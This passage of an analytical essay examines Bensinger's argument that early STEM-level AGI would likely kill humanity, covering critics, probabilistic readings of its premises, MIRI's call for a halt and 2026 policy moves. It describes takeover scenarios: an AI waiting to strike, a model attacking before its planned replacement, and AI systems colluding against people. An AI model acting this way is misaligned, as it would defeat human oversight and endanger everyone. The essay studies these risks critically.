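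Another commenter put the objection in economic terms, suggesting that technological progress grows only with the logarithm of cognition. On this model, a thousandfold increase in a system's thinking power gives only three times the boost of a tenfold increase. The commenter expected AI to transform the world gradually because, beyond some point, more thinking can't replace experiments or reveal every problem in an unexplored field in advance. Someone replied that technology did not arrive gradually with humans, since other animals had essentially none and then a slightly different brain produced all of it.

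The logarithm is a guess, and the commenter gave no data for it. The commenter also treats cognition as a single quantity, which Soares denies when he prefers the engineers to the six-year-olds. But the example of humans doesn't prove Soares right. Better brains made technology possible, yet people had them for tens of thousands of years before anyone built a steam engine.

The same commenter objected that the argument moves from "could" to "will". An AGI might conceivably become vastly more capable overnight, but that is no reason to expect it, or to assume that the first system to make a hostile move would be strong enough to win. The usual reply is that an intelligent system would wait until it was sure of winning, but a model whose developers plan to replace it next year might have to act before then or lose its chance. If some systems took the risk and failed, people would get a warning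 that Bensinger's argument doesn't allow for.

Researchers can already check the protein design part of Soares's example, and the results give him some support. In 2026 Anthropic had Claude design binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Engineers have historically needed months for each target, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Claude chose where on the target to bind, ran existing design and folding programs, and screened the candidates, in one case over a 48-hour session. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*, Claude had a prompt of about 16,000 words explaining the procedure. In a separate test, Claude interpreted raw instrument files from a contract laboratory and put a compound's purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's own figure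 of 96.33%.

Adaptyv Bio, a company that tests proteins, judged Claude at least expert-level at operating these design tools. On whether AI could now cure all diseases, the company answered, "Well no, not yet." The work shows that computation can replace months of skilled labour at one stage, but it still took laboratory tests to confirm that the binders worked. Soares's machines would also have to carry out a plan, whereas a binder only has to stick to its target.

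A year earlier, Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, said he had "no illusions" that AI would overcome the physical limits of research, and he did not expect three-year clinical trials to shrink to a month (Newsio, *Anthropic launches Claude Life Sciences to give researchers an AI efficiency boost*, 2025). This supports the objection for medicine, but less so for weapons, because trials take years largely to establish that a drug helps patients without harming them, and a system trying to kill people could skip that step.

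### Rivals and imitators

Bensinger tentatively guesses that there won't be many different STEM-level AGIs before one can destroy the world, but he doesn't think having many would make people much safer. He argues that if one could kill everyone by itself, the others would have no reason to protect people, since they wouldn't value human survival either, and would have some reason to help it get rid of potential competitors. If no single system is strong enough, he expects them to cooperate.

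Bensinger's answer omits the threat that X poses to the other systems. An agent with a decisive advantage over humanity probably has one over them too, so they would have reason to stop X from seizing power even if they don't care about people, and people might survive as a side effect. Cooperation is also risky among conspirators with different goals, because any of them could do better by reporting the plot to the humans who run its hardware. Bensinger's answer is more convincing if the systems are much better than people at making agreements with one another that hold.

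Claim 3b matters when the first developers are careful, because less careful ones may catch up. Bensinger points out that other groups did not need ten years to match GPT-3 or ChatGPT. The week he published, people in the field were discussing a leaked memo by a Google employee. The employee argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage and that open-source models would win. Mowshowitz wrote in his newsletter that "we live in a highly doomed world" if the memo was right, though he was not persuaded by it.

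The precedent is imperfect, because OpenAI had publicly shown what GPT-3 and ChatGPT could do. A company that kept a dangerous system to itself would reveal less, though rivals might steal the system or discover the same methods. The cost of computing would not protect anyone for long. The binder sessions used as many as 12,500 chip-hours over two days, or about 260 Nvidia H100 chips at a time, which many organisations could rent. Training a leading model takes far more computing, but anyone who obtains a trained model can skip that step.

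3b can hold even if imitators trail by a year or two, because they would still arrive inside Bensinger's five-year window. A longer delay would, however, give a cautious leader or a government more time to act.

Once many developers can build such a system, 3c needs little further argument. Bensinger observes that plenty of incautious people think alignment is silly. Yudkowsky expected Meta to build the most powerful unrestricted AI it could, and thought OpenAI would probably do the same, on the excuse that Google would otherwise get there first. Even if each of twenty developers had only a 10% chance of deploying a lethal system, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 88%, assuming their decisions were independent. They wouldn't be fully independent, since a frightening accident or a strict law would affect all of them.

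### If the premise is false

Four days after the essay appeared, Mowshowitz wrote that the third premise was the one he and most others doubted most, and that Bensinger had offered "too little to justify it". The criticism is fair for 3a in particular. Lacking a canonical case from MIRI, Bensinger cites a few suggestive comparisons, none of which shows how much physical experimentation a system could skip.

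Mowshowitz nevertheless expected ruin. Arguments like Bensinger's were some, but not most, of his reasons. He saw many more obstacles to survival even if the premise was false or nobody ever built a fully STEM-level system, and he had relatively little hope that any of the other premises was wrong.

Elsewhere in the same issue, while discussing whether AI systems should have rights, he described how people could lose control without a sudden attack. Systems that think faster than humans and can copy themselves would outcompete them economically, and if they also had legal rights, they would win elections. To keep control, people would have to resist strong commercial incentives to loosen it, year after year. This could happen without nanotechnology or a single system able to defeat everyone else. But it could take much longer than five years, so it would not make Bensinger's conclusion about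 early STEM-level AGI true as written.

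## Does the conclusion follow, and will breakthroughs come in time?

Bensinger's conclusion follows from his five premises because the fourth, Conditional Ruin, is that the others are enough to make ruin very likely. Anyone can make an argument valid by adding a premise like that, so the main question is whether three claims that each hold only "as a strong default" can together make it very likely that everyone dies.

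### Three defaults and one conclusion

Bensinger expected this objection and wrote in the paper that he could answer it by switching to a probabilistic argument or stipulating that "strong default" means strong enough to make the fourth premise true. Beyond that, he thought the premise "fairly obvious at a glance".

The stipulation makes Conditional Ruin true by definition, but it also makes the first three premises harder to accept. Someone who agreed that AI systems won't value human survival "by default", taking this to mean about an 80% chance, might have to withdraw that agreement.

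A probabilistic version shows how strong the defaults would have to be. The numbers here are only an illustration, and none of them are Bensinger's. Suppose premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 each have a probability of 0.9, given that the ones before are true:

P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3) = 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

If each premise has a probability of 0.97, the probability that all of them are true is 0.89. At 0.8 each, it falls to 0.41. Reaching 0.9 requires about 0.974 for each premise. Someone can be quite confident in every premise and still give only two-to-one odds that all of them are true.

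The words "given that the ones before are true" matter because the premises aren't independent. If alignment is as hard as Bensinger thinks, that is a reason to believe both premise 1 and premise 2, so anyone who accepts one should raise their estimate of the other. Four claims that each have a probability of 0.9 on their own can have any joint probability between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on how they are correlated.

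The calculation also covers only one route to ruin. The remaining 34% includes worlds where somebody uses such a system to kill people deliberately, where people lose control slowly, or where a breakthrough arrives but isn't good enough. If half of those worlds also ended in ruin, the total would be about 83%. Multiplying the premises therefore gives a minimum probability of ruin, and a critic who cites the 66% against Bensinger has to explain why the other worlds would be safe.

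The number of AI systems also somewhat strengthens Bensinger's case. The defaults don't have to hold for all of them, since one system with the motive and the power would be enough to cause a disaster unless something stopped it. But developers who use similar methods will tend to succeed or fail together, so a hundred systems may amount to far fewer than a hundred independent chances of disaster.

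### A gap of five years

Inadequacy covers breakthroughs made before STEM-level AGI is invented, but the conclusion covers systems built in the five years after its invention. Because invention can come up to a year before any such system exists, the period that Inadequacy covers could end before anyone has switched one on.

Suppose researchers find a dependable way to give machines safe goals eighteen months after AGI is invented, or the first systems frighten governments into enforcing a worldwide ban after six months. Inadequacy would still be true in both cases, but at least one of the first three premises would no longer apply, because those premises describe what happens without breakthroughs and don't specify when the breakthroughs must come.

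Bensinger could close the gap by adding that no breakthrough will come between invention and the first system able to kill everyone. He expects that interval to be short, and remarks that dangerous systems would have to appear well before the five years are up, or other developers wouldn't have time to copy them. But the added claim is harder to defend than Inadequacy, because researchers would have better tools in those months than ever before and governments would have clearer evidence.

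Some of Bensinger's own hopes also depend on this interval, because they involve a pivotal act that would come after AGI is invented. He wrote in the comments that humanity would probably destroy itself before it built nanotechnology without AGI, so he had "at least somewhat more hope" in using powerful AI to build it.

### Other ways to make the case

Erhardt published his version for analytic philosophers five days after Bensinger's essay. It has sixteen numbered steps, but its conclusion depends mainly on two claims: most possible utility functions are hostile to human values, and gradient descent is an unreliable way to give a machine a utility function. If both are true, he argues, the machine will most likely get a hostile one. He supports the first claim by pointing out that resources are limited, so maximising one function takes resources away from others. For the second, he relies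 on the comparison between gradient descent and natural selection.

Erhardt has to show that AI systems will have utility functions and that gradient descent will produce them. Bensinger needs neither claim, at least officially, since he counts almost any competent steering as having goals and doesn't tie his argument to one training method. But Erhardt assumes a powerful AI exists, and he doesn't have to show that developers will build one soon or that nobody will find a solution first. He also concludes only that the world will move towards being hostile to human values, which is less specific than saying everyone will die.

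Erhardt's inference depends on what "unreliable" means. An archer who usually misses the bullseye is unreliable, but her arrows still land near it far more often than in the next field. Erhardt needs a process so unreliable that nearness to the target hardly matters. "Hostile" is also weak here, because it covers any two functions that compete for resources. Neighbours who want the same strip of land are hostile in this sense, but they rarely kill each other. Erhardt acknowledged that not all of his steps were deductively valid. He also mentioned that Chalmers had come up with his own formulation after talking to Yudkowsky, but didn't reproduce it.

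The philosopher Leonard Dung later argued for a different conclusion, that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, possibly by causing extinction. He has four premises:

1. Recent progress suggests that people could build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100.
2. If they can build it, commercial incentives and failures to coordinate mean that somebody will.
3. Alignment is hard and many groups may build powerful AI, so some of it will be misaligned.
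4. Disempowering humanity is useful for a wide range of misaligned goals, so such an AI will try to do it.

Dung's argument depends on when STEM-level AGI is built. If nobody built it until 2150, his argument would fail but Bensinger's could still be sound, because Bensinger counts from its invention. Unlike Bensinger, though, Dung doesn't need the catastrophe to happen within five years or to kill everybody. A breakthrough at one careful company wouldn't necessarily refute him, since his third premise requires only that somebody else gets alignment wrong. But his argument would then also require that the careful company's systems be unable to stop the misaligned one.

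One critic complained that Dung's term "disempowerment" was too vague. It could mean that people receive less than 1% of the world's income but still live very well, or that they live in permanent poverty and oppression. The critic roughly expected the comfortable version and didn't mind it. Dung conceded that he could have been clearer, and said he mainly meant oppression or extinction. Bensinger avoids the vagueness by writing "kill all humans", but he then has to rule out the comfortable version.

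The same critic argued that economists' models of war don't predict that rivals will fight just because they have different values. War is wasteful, so two well-informed sides can usually find a settlement that both prefer. If an AI had a 99% chance of winning a war, and fighting would use up 1% of the prize's value to it, it would accept any settlement that gave it more than 98% of the prize. Peace would be possible, but people would keep at most 2%. Another participant replied that the two sides can still fail to settle if they disagree about their odds. If the AI thinks its chance of winning is 99% and people think theirs is 50%, each side will demand more than the other will give.

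This objection is stronger against Dung than against Bensinger, who claims only that AI systems would kill people when they could do so easily and reliably. If an AI were almost certain to win and would lose almost nothing by fighting, it would have reason to leave people at most a tiny share. Whether people could live on that share depends on how much there is to divide and whether the AI would keep the bargain once it no longer had to.

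### Why Inadequacy is stronger than it needs to be

Bensinger wrote that his fifth premise is "obviously a lot stronger than the conclusion requires". It rules out any breakthrough in alignment or global coordination, although his conclusion would still hold after a breakthrough too small to prevent catastrophe. He kept the strong version because he didn't expect any breakthrough. He added that when a stronger claim than necessary is justified, disaster looks "more overdetermined", which is a reason for an extraordinary response.

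A single breakthrough would therefore refute the argument as written without refuting the conclusion. If researchers learned to detect lies in a model's internals but couldn't control its goals, everyone might still die. But Inadequacy would be false, and the first two premises would no longer apply, because they hold only without alignment breakthroughs.

Bensinger also seems less sure of the premise than its wording suggests. The premise is that breakthroughs are "very likely" not to come, but in his explanation he only "weakly" predicts that there won't be any. If a weak prediction means a probability of 0.6 or so, the argument can't show that ruin is very likely. He is probably more confident that no *sufficient* breakthrough will come. Adding "sufficient" to the premises would repair the argument, but only if he could say in advance what would count as sufficient. If it meant "enough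 to prevent ruin", Inadequacy would amount to the claim that nothing will prevent ruin, and the other premises would add little.

Bensinger wrote that his case for pessimism rests on alignment and the safe use of AI being difficult, strange and new technical problems, and much less on strong claims about society. He had a low opinion of governments' sanity, but he thought MIRI expected less of governments than others did mainly because it expected abrupt jumps in capability, which would leave governments little time to react. If progress turns out to be gradual and visible, that reason is much weaker.

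### Could AI do the alignment work?

The most popular proposal for a breakthrough is to have AI systems find one. A few days after the essay came out, the Twitter user Anthrupad asked doubters which premise they rejected, and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind asked whether anybody had properly answered the arguments. One reply, as Anthrupad summarised it, was that current systems are good at mathematics and still safe, so perhaps people can get a lot of intellectual work from AI that never reasons strategically and use it to solve the hard parts of alignment.

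Krier found the proposal persuasive, provided that people put enough resources into it, which he didn't think they were doing. Mowshowitz called it a very good idea, well worth exploring, but said people would actually have to do it. He wrote that it's an interesting question whether advanced systems inevitably become agents, but that it stops being interesting if everybody keeps rushing to turn every AI into an agent.

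Andrea Miotti objected that real autonomous research requires planning. He thought most plans to have uncontrolled AI solve the problem of controlling AI looked like "a (literal!) Deus ex machina". Krier answered that the systems don't need to be fully autonomous. He gave the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which had led to huge progress without being autonomous. He doubted that anyone would solve alignment without bounded AI of this kind.

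The researcher known as Davidad then described the most detailed version:

1. AI systems help build a scientific model of the world that a team of human scientists can understand, though no one person could understand all of it.
2. Language models translate human concepts into precise conditions in that model. Davidad suggested "clean water" and "violation of important boundaries", which he thought easier to specify than "good".
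3. Another system, shut in a box with no contact with people, searches for an engineering plan that meets the conditions with high reliability and few surprising side effects. The plan must end in an orderly shutdown after a short time.
4. AI helps produce a mathematical proof that the plan meets the conditions, and a trusted program checks the proof before the plan leaves the box.

Someone objected that methods for verifying neural networks were falling behind their size. Davidad agreed that his scheme wasn't feasible yet, but he extrapolated from the results of a verification competition that researchers could verify trillion-parameter networks by 2030. He added that the growth in training runs must not continue in the meantime.

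AI has since become far better at proving theorems, which helps with the fourth step but less with the first two. A proof can guarantee that a plan is safe in the model, but if the model leaves out something important about the world, the guarantee doesn't cover it. And a boxed system that produces only checked plans will probably be slower than a rival's unrestricted agent, which is why Davidad also needed limits on training.

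Mowshowitz saw no conflict between these proposals and Bensinger's thesis. This seems right, because Davidad's scheme, if it worked, would be the kind of breakthrough that Bensinger's premises make an exception for. The disagreement is over whether anyone will finish the scheme in time.

### From a pivotal act to a halt

*The Problem* (2025) is MIRI's public statement on artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. Bensinger was the main author, with major contributions from Mitchell Howe, according to a footnote in the LessWrong version. Soares and Yudkowsky reviewed it. Unlike the 2023 essay, it represents MIRI's position and estimates the chance of extinction. MIRI's research leadership put that chance at "upward of 90%" if governments don't respond aggressively and soon.

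That estimate applies only if governments fail to act. Bensinger made their failure a premise in 2023, but MIRI argued in 2025 that they could still prevent the catastrophe. It called for a worldwide ban on developing ASI, at least until scientists agree that ASI can be developed without destroying humanity. As an immediate step, it proposed an "off switch". To create one, governments would track the relevant hardware, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree on who can order a shutdown. MIRI thought rules in the United States and a few allied countries wouldn't be enough.

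A halt requires governments to cooperate, but unlike a pivotal act, it doesn't require a powerful machine that does what its operators want, which Bensinger considers extremely difficult to build. The change is partly one of emphasis, because the 2023 essay had already called for some way to stop before STEM-level AGI or before it spreads. In its comments, however, Bensinger doubted that humanity had the technology to pause AI progress indefinitely, and looked to emulated researchers or powerful AI for help. Yudkowsky also raised the idea of a moratorium in his answer to Chalmers. He suggested what he called "a wack plan", in which a weaker AI might then help scientists make people smarter, and those people might solve alignment.

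MIRI rejected the idea of using unaligned AI to align ASI. It also doubted that a well-funded crash programme would work, because too few people can tell a real solution from a lethal one, and whoever hired them would need the same skill. It thought the work could easily take several generations of researchers.

Readers on LessWrong disputed the statement's assumption that AI "vastly outstrips" people at a task almost as soon as it can do the task at all. One person conceded in reply that this was exaggerated, since the gap was about eight years in Go and about forty in chess. A commenter then argued that if roughly human-level systems exist for several years, researchers can study how they go wrong and use them to work on alignment and guard against stronger systems. According to a comment in the same discussion, a three-year window would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. Another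 participant estimated a 60% or so chance that AI systems would not scheme until somewhat after they had overtaken top human experts at nearly everything.

These estimates are relevant to the gap in Bensinger's argument because the window they describe falls largely after invention. A defender of MIRI's position replied that people who count on the window are too confident about what it will look like, and that their hopes would tend to fail together. Five independent plans with a 10% chance each give a 41% chance that at least one works. If they all depend on the same thing, such as having enough time, the chance could be close to 10%.

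*Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025), a reply on the blog Bayesian Investor, strongly supports the off switch but expresses more doubt about a long halt. MIRI has continued to push for one. In November 2025 its governance team published a draft treaty, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some research while leaving current, safe applications available. In *Announcing*, a June 2026 newsletter, Horowitz Friedman and Bensinger urged readers to ask their political representatives to support an international halt. They also quoted a statement in which Anthropic favoured making it possible to slow or temporarily stop the most advanced AI work.

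### Where the breakthroughs stood in December 2026

Official opinion on alignment had come close to Bensinger's. On 29 November the heads of the UK's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques could make more capable systems safe. This supports the alignment half of Inadequacy, although systems without guarantees could still behave well most of the time.

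Coordination had moved much further. The day after the letter, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and asked other countries to agree that people must always keep control of it. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), listed four things he wants in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027:

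- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers disclose risks and quickly report incidents.
- Independent experts check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these is a halt. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) described a plan that goes further. It calls for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China that would spread the approach to superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. That would give researchers much of the time Bensinger says they lack, but both governments would have to agree to it.

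Members of the US Congress had put forward three serious bills, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal use, and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues conclude that officials could use it to effectively ban fully automated AI research.

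Bensinger wrote in 2023 that Inadequacy should look like "a moving target" if things were going well, and politically it now does. Legislators are drafting limits on the pace of AI progress while systems are still short of his threshold of STEM-level AGI, earlier than a reader of the essay might have expected. But none of the bills is law, and none would bind a developer in another country. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to take effect, although the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. If a company realised on the day the act passed that it could build a STEM-level AGI within a year, it could have the system running six months before most of the rules applied.
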